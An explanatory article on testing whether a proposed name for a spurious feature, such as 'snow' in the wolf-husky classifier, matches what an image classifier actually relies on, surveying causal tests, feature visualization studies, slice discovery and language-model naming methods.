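# Verifying that a text-named spurious feature is the one a vision model actually uses

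## What it means for a name to match what a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "wolf" or "husky", based on its pixels. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the settings of these operations on labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. The network outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

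Training does not specify how the network should tell the classes apart. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can score well by responding to the grass. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut, or a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and it fails when the data change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those images: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or use the location. Test images with the same layout cannot show which rule the network uses. When the positions no longer followed the pattern,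 accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been using location.

Geirhos and colleagues could list the candidate rules because they had drawn the images. With photographs, someone first has to propose a name for the cue ("grass", "snow", "watermark"), and the classifier may not depend on the named attribute.

### Correlation and reliance

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes a correlation in the world and the data from a model's reliance on that correlation, two things that everyday usage blurs. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, but the data alone cannot establish that a trained model classifies birds by the water.

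A name taken from an explanation method's score can refer to a feature that has no effect on the classifier's output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on a dataset in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough training data, the network returned the same prediction when they flipped a bar's colour. Yet TCAV, a method that scores how important a human-chosen concept is to a class, gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and label caused the high score.

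A classifier causally relies on an attribute, such as colour, if changing that attribute while holding everything else in the image fixed changes the classifier's output. A copy of an image with only that attribute changed is called a counterfactual image, and the average change in output over many pairs of original and counterfactual images is called the causal concept effect. Ablation is a less precise intervention, in which the experimenter removes or blanks part of the input, or part of the network's internal activity, and observes what depends on it.

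Many names now come from vision-language models, which relate images to text. The usual example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer in direction and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so CLIP can classify a picture by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's. The same comparison scores how well a phrase such as "snow in the background" fits a photograph, but that score doesn't show whether another classifier relies on snow.

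### From a word to a change of pixels

Goyal and colleagues describe a causal chain that runs from concepts to image and from image to output, and they point out that the second link is mechanical. Anyone who has the network can run it on any array of pixels and read the exact logits. The first link is less clear because an image file has no setting for snow. Someone has to decide which pixels to alter and what to put there, and it is uncertain whether that edit makes the change that the word describes.

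Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) explain in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* why it is hard in principle to change a named feature alone. An image's pixels constitute its features, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing them. So nobody can change the snow without changing pixels, and the pixels that make up the snow also make up a bright region, a smooth region and a white strip along the lower edge. Repainting them as grass changes all of these together. The definition of the causal concept effect assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, and Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail where concepts exclude each other. Ground cover is such a case, because removing snow means putting something in its place. Grass, mud and flat grey produce three different counterfactual images, with possibly three different effects on the logit.

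Artificial images can be edited exactly, which removes part of the difficulty. In the UrbanCars dataset, each picture shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background, and both the background and the second object serve as shortcuts. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes matched pairs from this dataset in which only the background layer differs, while the car's outline, pose and scale and the second object stay identical. A test with these pairs can support the name "background" but nothing more specific, because two backgrounds differ in colour, brightness, texture and content together.

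### The wolf and husky classifier

The most familiar example of a named shortcut comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They made it bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice, by hand-picking 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, trained on features from the first max-pooling layer of Google's Inception network, an early layer where such networks mostly detect local colours and edges. On 60 further images, it predicted "Wolf" if there was "snow (or light background at the bottom)" and "Husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

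The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right; the other two were a husky on snow labelled "Wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "Husky". Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then answered again after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduces. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels and runs many ablations, each time greying out a random selection of patches and recording the classifier's output. It then fits a simple linear model that gives each patch a weight.

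Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They also describe no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may explain some of the change, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 12 to 25.

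The study is weaker evidence about the word "snow". Three evaluators read the answers and marked a student as correct for mentioning "snow, background, or equivalent", so "the background" and "snow" counted as the same answer, although they are different hypotheses. The paper's parenthesis allows another hypothesis, that any light ground will do. LIME's patches do not distinguish between them, because greying out a patch of snow removes the snow, its whiteness and its brightness together. Later accounts tend to omit these details. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists "wolf because of snow in the background" among popular examples of shortcuts and does not mention there that Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced the fault on purpose.

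### How a name can fail

Suppose the proposed name is "snow" and the only evidence is the classifier's behaviour on those 60 photographs. Several quite different classifiers would have behaved the same way.

The name might describe a feature that only correlates with the one the classifier uses. Photographs taken in snow often share a flat light and a bluish cast. If the classifier responded to the cast, painting out the snow under the same light would leave the answer "Wolf" unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote from animal psychology in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, despite their poor colour vision. The ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell, because the rats had been using the odour of the paint. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues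 (2026) imagine a similar case, in which a bird classifier identifies cardinals by their crest but every picture of a cardinal comes with the explanation "has red plumage", which looks correct because cardinals are red.

A name can also be too broad or too narrow. "Background", which the evaluators accepted, is too broad if it covers many changes that don't affect the output. Someone who tested it by swapping a meadow for a forest could see no change and wrongly conclude that the background plays no part. "Snow" is too narrow if pale sand or a concrete yard also produces "Wolf", as the wording "light background at the bottom" suggests. In that case, a developer who deleted every snowy photograph from the training data might not remove the shortcut.

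The cue may also be compound, since the same wording has two parts, lightness and position. Perhaps both have to be present, so snow on a distant hillside near the top of the frame has no effect. The name "light background" would then cover only part of the cue, and it would pass or fail tests depending on where in the frame the test images were light.

A name can be accurate even though the classifier also uses other cues independently of the named one. UrbanCars, for example, was built with two cues. *MiMu* (2025) trained models on images with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut, or both. On test images with the shortcuts scrambled, models trained with the background shortcut alone did worst, those trained with the watermark alone did better, and those trained with both fell in between. The paper interprets this as reduced reliance on the background. If so, a classifier's reliance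 on one cue depends partly on which other cues were in the training data, and describing only its use of the background would leave out part of what the model uses.

Finally, there may be no ordinary word for the feature. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes two artificial shortcuts. One is a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, which is easy to describe. The other is a faint mask of random noise over the whole image, with a different mask for each class. The word "noise" does not distinguish the classes, since both have it, and the masks differ only in their arrays of numbers. This is a worse problem than a cue that has a name but that a particular method cannot explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the latter, a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro", which LIME cannot explain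 by the presence or absence of patches. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that human and machine concepts differ in general and that people will have to coin new words for the machine ones. This position paper's demonstrations concern the length and variety of language models' responses, so it gives a reason to expect unnameable visual cues but does not measure how common they are.

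### Three claims and two tests

The sentence "the classifier uses snow" combines three claims that need different evidence: that snow affects the output, that "snow" is the right description of what has the effect, and that the classifier uses no other shortcut that would persist if the snow were gone. Snow can affect the output merely because it is pale, in which case the description is wrong. Even when "snow" correctly describes one cue, a watermark can affect the output just as much.

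Experimenters test these claims with two kinds of intervention. One is a necessity test, which removes the named attribute from images that contain it. If the prediction score falls, it depended in those images on something the edit removed.

A sufficiency test adds the attribute to images that lack it, or shows the model the attribute alone. If the model then makes the prediction, whatever the edit added was enough to produce it in those images.

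Both tests are causal, but "necessity" and "sufficiency" also have weaker meanings. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) sets out logical, probabilistic and causal variants. In the probabilistic variant, the sufficiency of snow for "Wolf" is the share of snowy pictures that receive that label, and its necessity is the share of pictures labeled "Wolf" that have snow. According to the published description of the 60 photographs, snow or light ground scored perfectly on both measures before anyone had altered an image.

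Even the causal tests need careful interpretation when a model combines cues. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses as an example a model with three features, each present (1) or absent (0), with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The output is positive when the weighted sum is at least 0.5. If the features are snow, bare trees and flat light, and the positive output is "Wolf", a picture containing all three gets a score of 0.6.

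| Features present | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, trees, flat light | 0.6 | Wolf |
| Trees, flat light | 0.2 | Husky |
| Snow alone | 0.4 | Husky |
| Snow, flat light | 0.5 | Wolf |
| Snow, trees | 0.5 | Wolf |

Snow is necessary, since without it the sum drops to 0.2, but it is not sufficient, since alone it reaches only 0.4. Removing the trees from the full picture doesn't change the predicted class, but removing them from a picture that has snow and trees without flat light changes it to "Husky". Mothilal and colleagues therefore treat necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree, measured by the fraction of contexts in which each holds. On datasets about income and credit, they found that the features ranked highest by LIME and a similar method, SHAP, were often neither necessary nor sufficient. These datasets were tables of personal data, where changing one entry is trivial,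 so there was no doubt about whether an edit matched the word for the feature.

With photographs, a name can pass both tests and still be wrong. If the wolf classifier responds to any pale ground, removing snow lowers the "Wolf" score and adding snow raises it, just as they would if "snow" were the right name. Only a picture that fits one description but not the other, such as a husky on white sand, can distinguish "snow" from "light background at the bottom". Showing that the classifier uses nothing else requires still more evidence, because an experimenter can rule out only the cues that somebody has thought to vary, or whose effects show up once snow no longer predicts the label.

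## Names that people give to what they see

People usually find a name to test by looking at a set of pictures and asking what they have in common. These may be photographs that most strongly activate some part of the network, synthetic images generated to activate it, or photographs that the model got wrong. Heat maps, which mark the regions that contributed to a prediction, are another common source of names.

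The "part of the network" is usually a unit, one of the small functions in a layer. For each image a unit outputs a number, its activation. In most of the studies below a unit is a channel, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in the picture, and its activation is the average over those positions. To name what a channel responds to, someone can run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the few with the highest activations. If these all show dogs' faces, the obvious name is "dog face", though the channel might respond only to the eyes, the nose or the fur.

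### Making a picture that activates a unit

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes how to generate, rather than search for, an image that strongly activates a chosen channel. A program starts with random noise, runs it through the network and reads the channel's activation. Because the network is differentiable, the program can also compute how a small change in each pixel would change the activation. It shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Each step replaces the image x with x + η∇a(x), where a(x) is the activation, ∇a(x) is the list of its derivatives with respect to the pixels, and η is a small step size. The same loop can produce an image for a whole class if a(x) is the class's logit. According to the article, logits give better images than probabilities, perhaps because the optimiser can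 raise a probability just by making the other classes unlikely.

Without further constraints, the loop mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. Practitioners therefore add constraints, known as regularisation. Some methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which also suppresses real edges. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The strongest constraint limits the search to images produced by a generative model trained on photographs.

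The article's main argument for optimising is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Grass should appear around a synthetic dog only if grass itself raises the activation. The constraints weaken this argument. When the constraint is a learned model of photographs, the article acknowledges, it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the generator. A generator trained on photographs of dogs on lawns could add grass even if grass doesn't raise the activation.

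One of the article's examples shows how a single picture can suggest the wrong name. The optimised image for one channel has eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might conclude that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images together, adding a term that pushed them to differ. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so the researchers settled on "fur texture" instead. The photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with that name, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The added term can also cause errors, because it sometimes makes unrelated details such as eyes appear. Some units don't fit a single name, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies.

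### Whether people can predict a unit from its pictures

If a picture gives someone the right idea about a channel, that person should be able to predict how the channel will respond to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, a choice they would get right half the time by guessing. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. The references were either synthetic images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or strongly activating photographs, which the researchers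 had intended only as a baseline.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images. With no reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, laypeople and people who knew vision networks did not differ significantly in performance. With a single reference image, participants scored 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% and 72%.

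These scores are close to the best case, since Borowski and colleagues chose photographs from opposite extremes. People can also do the task by matching images, without naming the feature correctly. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who calls it "dog face" will still choose the right photograph nearly every time, because the faces have eyes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, covered parts of photographs to separate features that occur together. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square filled with its average colour. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants looked at nine reference images and tried to choose the copy that activated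 the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responded to eyes should have chosen the copy with the eyes visible.

Each version of the experiment had 50 crowdworkers. They were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic images. They did about as well with natural photographs, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch as they did with synthetic images, although the blurred photographs pointed directly to the relevant feature. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Ignoring the channel and always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave the right answer 63% of the time.

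People scored about seven percentage points higher with the pictures than with the covered photographs alone, and about four points higher than the simple rule. The task may account for part of the difficulty, because a patch of fixed size can't cover every feature neatly. The results also differed greatly between channels, and one that apparently responded to yellow and black was easy. Both studies used the same network and visualization method, so the exact percentages may not hold for others. But people who can't tell which half of a dog matters to a channel are unlikely to have named what it detects accurately.

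### Pictures unrelated to normal processing

People may also fail because the picture has little to do with how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered trained networks to show that this can happen. They added units that controlled the network's response to synthetic visualizations but had almost no effect on its response to photographs, so they could choose what a visualization would show, including the Mona Lisa. In one network, they gave every unit in the last layer another unit's picture, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units of a layer had almost identical pictures, and accuracy didn't change.

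Few developers would sabotage their own network this way, and Geirhos and colleagues present the alterations mainly as a proof of concept. They then tested an ordinary InceptionV1 by making a visualization for each class and comparing the activations it produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs of the class. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The score was roughly 0 over the first two thirds of the network, so the activations for a synthetic cat were no closer to those for a real cat than the activations for a photograph of another class were. The score rose in the last third. The experiment covered only one visualization method and only the units of the final layer, but the meaning of those units is known because each stands for one class.

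Visualizations also have a mathematical limitation. They approximate the image that activates a unit most, but the location of a function's maximum is little help in predicting its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues consider a viewer who knows a unit's maximum and minimum activations, knows which images produce them, and uses a fixed rule to predict the activation on other images. They prove that for any unit and any such rule, another possible unit has the same maximum and minimum at the same images, but the rule's prediction for it is wrong on some image by at least half the difference between the maximum and minimum. The viewer could do as well by always guessing the midpoint, and knowing that the function is a trained neural network doesn't help.

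This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but visualizations can still be informative on average, as the 82% in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues suggests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm, and always alongside other evidence such as real photographs. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because the set of top photographs can be manipulated too.

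### Realistic pictures that raise or lower an activation

Newer methods address some of these problems by producing images that look like photographs. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a generator that turns random noise and a text into a realistic picture over a series of steps. The noise and the encoded text determine the picture, so a program can compute how to adjust both to raise or lower a chosen unit's activation in another network. The program can also start from a real photograph by first finding the noise and text that reproduce it. Penalizing changes to the main object then leaves the background free to vary.

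The method gives a more direct view of units that other researchers had labelled as spurious. Raising one such unit, associated with the class "fiddler crab", added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. Raising and lowering a unit associated with "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The table shows the classifier's confidence in the correct class for four photographs from the paper.

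| Photograph | Unit lowered | Original | Unit raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, first | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Fiddler crab, second | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Prairie chicken, first | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Prairie chicken, second | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

An older method, which optimised the pixels directly, raised the crab unit's activation to 9.76 on the first photograph, compared with 5.74 for DiG-IN. But the resulting picture looked artificial, and the model's confidence in "fiddler crab" dropped to zero. The image that activates a unit most can therefore be a poor guide to what the unit does on ordinary photographs.

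Realistic images can also show that a name is too broad. Augustin and colleagues found four units in another network that all seemed to respond to water. When they made images for one unit, the other three barely responded. Each unit appeared to detect a particular kind of water, so labeling all four "water" would have hidden their differences.

Even so, "sand" is a person's interpretation of what changed between two pictures. Sand's colour and grain appear along with it, as with the snow behind the wolves, and the generator may also change other things that usually belong to a beach. In a user study by Augustin and colleagues, 30 volunteers judged the realism of images altered to change the predicted class, and the quality of the change. The study doesn't show whether people name a unit more accurately when its pictures are realistic.

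### Naming a group of errors

People can also look for a name by examining the network's mistakes, without inspecting its internals. If a detector misses many stop signs and most of those photographs show snow, "snow" is a natural guess. Slice discovery algorithms search a labelled dataset for slices, which are groups of similar images on which the model often fails. A person then describes each slice.

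In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether the descriptions were true. They trained a network to detect which objects appear in everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and chose five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms then grouped the photographs into slices. DOMINO groups images by their CLIP vectors, the model's predictions and the true labels, while PLANESPOT uses the model's internal activations and its confidence. Each algorithm produced four slices per object, for a total of 40. Another 20 slices containing randomly chosen errors served as a baseline.

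The participants were 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each worked through 12 slices without knowing which algorithm had produced them. For each slice, a student saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, described the group the model did badly on, and marked the images that matched the description. Three different students described each slice, which gave 180 descriptions in total.

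To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the text. They looked through the 80 closest matches and kept up to 40 that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found fewer than 15 matching images for 44 descriptions, which left 136.

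| Source of the slice | Descriptions that proved correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PLANESPOT | 49% |
| DOMINO | 73% |

Overall, 51% were correct. Only the difference between DOMINO and the random errors was statistically significant. DOMINO may have led partly because CLIP was used both to build its slices and to find the images for the check. The check was also not fully independent, because its images came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched. The search method affected the results too. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching images was 47% with the standard search and 30% with one that favoured images that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone. The ranking of the three conditions nevertheless stayed the same in all the variations that the researchers tried.

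A description that fitted most of its slice was no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was only 0.06. Among descriptions of the algorithms' slices that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those slices. Johnson and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the algorithms look for errors. If a detector finds most giraffes standing beside zebras but misses a few, an algorithm may group those few together. A viewer will then describe the group accurately but be wrong that the detector generally misses giraffes beside zebras.

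The students often disagreed, too. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices, and three different ones for 30%. One slice they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza. But even a correct description establishes only that the model does worse on such images. The broccoli might be hard to detect because of the pizza, because the pieces are small, or because melted cheese covers them.

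### Writing down rival names

Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams use the disagreement by discussing several candidate descriptions of a slice. They also suggest that tools retrieve images that contradict a description, whereas most existing tools look for similar ones. An investigator can apply both ideas before running any test by listing several rival names and writing down the result expected under each one for images that fit some of the names but not others.

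Take the fiddler crab. "Sand" fits the pictures, but so do "pale ground" and "fine-grained surface". Here is what each name predicts about the classifier's confidence when someone places the same crab on three other surfaces:

| Proposed name | Black volcanic sand | Smooth white board | Dark asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | High | Low | Low |
| Pale ground | Low | High | Low |
| Fine-grained surface | High | Low | High |

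The list should include names broader and narrower than the first guess, and it helps if several people write their lists separately. They should look at many images, including some that barely activate the unit, since both practices improved people's predictions in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues.

The predictions need to be specific enough to be proven wrong. "Low" should mean a fall of a size fixed in advance, like the 20-point threshold in the slice study. The names also need clear boundaries. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", where two people could disagree about which photographs qualify. An investigator who settles such cases only after seeing the model's answers can make almost any name fit.

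The results may also match none of the rows. Low confidence on all three surfaces would suggest a compound cue, such as pale sand. If confidence stays high on all three, the ground probably matters less than the pictures suggested, and the investigator needs new names to test.

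## Names produced by language models and vision-language models

A classifier may have a thousand classes and far more internal units, too many for people to inspect. Many recent methods therefore have a language model or vision-language model name the feature. This model may describe images that the classifier got wrong, images that activate a unit, the classifier's feature vectors, or images generated to activate the classifier.

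### Keywords from captions of errors

Bias-to-text starts from errors, as the slice discovery algorithms do. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take the images of one class that the classifier got wrong and have a captioning model write a sentence about each. A keyword extractor picks out the words that recur. Some of these fit every image of the class, so the researchers use CLIP to compute a score for each keyword a:

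s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

Here sim(a, wrong) is the average cosine similarity, or agreement in direction, between CLIP's vector for the word and its vectors for the misclassified images. The second term is the same average for the correctly classified images.

One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85 on the paper's scale and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.09. For a classifier that recognised blond hair in celebrity portraits, the method returned the word "man".

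These words describe where the classifier fails, so they name the opposite of the cue, as Kim and colleagues point out. "Man" means the classifier misses blond men, which suggests it associates blond hair with women. "Forest" is harder to interpret. The classifier might treat water as evidence for a waterbird or trees as evidence for a landbird, or it might have trouble finding a bird among bamboo stems. Other keywords have nothing to do with shortcuts. In ImageNet, "bee" came up for the class "fly" because some images of bees were mislabeled as flies.

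Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker support than it seems, because both numbers depend on the same CLIP similarities. Retraining gives better evidence. They used the keywords to sort the training images into groups, then trained a new classifier with a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.4% on the portraits. The keywords therefore pick out groups on which the original classifier fails, but "forest", "woods" and "bamboo" would pick out much the same photographs, so the gain can't show which word describes the cue.

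### Descriptions of what activates a unit

MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) describes single units. It uses an image-to-text model to describe the images that activate a unit most strongly, and favours a description that is much more likely for these images than for images in general (high pointwise mutual information). Without that correction, it would tend to choose vague phrases that fit almost any image.

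Other methods choose names from a list. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match a unit's activating images with words from a large vocabulary. INVERT uses a labelled dataset and picks the label whose images the unit best separates from the rest.

Researchers have often checked such descriptions by comparing them with what human annotators wrote about the same images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that agreement shows only that the description fits the images that activate the unit most, which may not represent how the unit behaves on other images.

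### Phrases retrieved from CLIP's space

Text-To-Concept (Moayeri et al., 2023) works on the classifier's feature vector z, the list of numbers that the final layer turns into logits. CLIP's vectors are in a different space, so the method first fits a map h(z) = Wz + b. It chooses W and b to minimise the mean squared distance between h(z) and CLIP's vector for the same image over a set of training images. A program can then compare h(z) with CLIP's vectors for any set of phrases and return the closest phrases.

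Text-To-Concept's ranking does not use the classifier's final layer, so it does not reflect which features the predicted class depends on. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives examples. For a photograph classified as "cat", Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". For another, in which the classifier had detected a person, its top phrases were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

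Their own method, TEXTER, tries to isolate the features that matter before looking for words:

1. It estimates how much each unit contributes to the class's logit. The technique, integrated gradients, adds up the logit's sensitivity to a unit while all the features grow from zero to their actual values.
2. It takes the six units with the largest contributions and optimises a synthetic image that activates them.
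3. It passes that image through the classifier and the map h, and retrieves the nearest phrases.

For the cat, the result was "whisker spots". The method at first worked badly on transformers, a newer type of vision network. One transformer assigned only 11% of the synthetic images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the features so that only a few entries are active at once, and the figure rose to 99%. But a network may process a synthetic image quite differently from a photograph even when the image triggers the right class, as Geirhos and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

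Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, map text into the classifier's space. They train the map on the class names and the final layer's weights for each class. They then use a language model to write a whole sentence, steering it towards the image's features.

### Images generated to excite the classifier

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires the classifier's weights but none of its training images. A language model fills the gaps in a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. Every step is differentiable, so the program can adjust a set of numbers that steer the language model towards words whose pictures score higher. It keeps the pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. A vision-language model then uses captions of these pictures to write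 a report on the cues that the classifier seems to rely on for that class.

In a user study, 100 people compared the generated pictures with heat maps for the same features. They favoured DEXTER for similarity in meaning and context, and an older method, DiffExplainer, for similarity in shape, texture and colour. The study evaluated the pictures, so it provides little evidence about whether the written reports are true.

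*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the derivatives with written feedback, for use on classifiers that outsiders can only query. An image generator draws a prompt, starting with "a picture of a random object", and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. A program turns this probability into a short instruction saying whether the score has risen and how large the next change should be. One language model then critiques the prompt and a second revises it. The loop runs for up to 1,000 steps, each taking about 15 seconds on two H100 GPUs. Whenever a prompt reaches a probability of 1%, the generator also draws each meaningful word in the prompt alone, and the program records the word's score. The program returns the five highest-scoring words.

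The single-word step resembles a sufficiency test, but the score is for the whole generated image, and a generator given the word "water" may add waves, swimmers and a horizon. Some of the results still suggest shortcuts. Water, waves or marine animals often triggered the class "snorkel" in one network, and typing scenes triggered "space bar" in another whether or not the key was visible.

The search fails when the cue is hard to put into words. Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys show dense foliage with subtle textures, and rewording the prompt for this class barely changed the probability. Some other systems, such as GIFT and SAIA, then test the names they propose.

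### Similarity is not influence

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, with seeds in the lower part of the picture. The classifier predicts "brambling". Text-To-Concept and TEXTER return phrases such as "feeding on ground" and "birdseed".

Both phrases fit what is visible, but CLIP's similarity score doesn't measure how the classifier's output would change if the seeds were removed. The score can therefore be high for a conspicuous object that has no effect on the prediction and low for a small patch of colour that determines it.

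Yamauchi and colleagues add that the phrases would suit many birds, so they can't explain why the classifier chose brambling. This argument isn't conclusive, because if most of the training pictures of bramblings were taken at feeders, the classifier might have learned to use the seeds, and "birdseed" would name a real shortcut. Similarly, TEXTER returned "glass aquarium" for a goldfish in one transformer, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether that network uses the tank. FaithTrace, the method proposed in the brambling paper, estimates a phrase's effect on the logit inside the network. It chose "orange mottled plumage" for the brambling.

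Grading the phrases by similarity repeats the problem. The TEXTER paper does this for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, comparing the phrases once with the photographs and once with TEXTER's synthetic images. These are the average CLIP similarities for one network, ResNet-50:

| How the phrases were chosen | Similarity to photographs | Similarity to synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidate list | 0.3079 | 0.2306 |
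| Text-To-Concept | 0.3174 | 0.2309 |
| TEXTER | 0.3108 | 0.2376 |

Each method scores highest on the kind of image it used to choose its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't directly measure whether a phrase describes the evidence the classifier used. They also ran a test that masks the region a phrase refers to, and TEXTER did best. But "cat body" and "striped pattern" refer to nearly the same pixels, so masking can't distinguish between them.

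UNBOX's main score compares the words the method produces with the name of the class. If a network responds to typing scenes for the class "space bar", a method that correctly reports this gets a lower score. Carnemolla and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect the classifier's bias rather than a fault in the method.

### Candidate lists and expected associations

Phrases chosen at random do nearly as well in the table because almost any phrase on a candidate list like TEXTER's sounds reasonable. TEXTER uses 130 candidates for each prediction. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph and the predicted class.

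If the real cue is missing from the list, the program still returns the closest phrase. The list would probably omit a watermark or a colour cast, because a language model prompted for features that distinguish a brambling is unlikely to mention either. Yamauchi and colleagues note that uniformly low similarities or an unstable ranking can be a sign that the real cue is missing.

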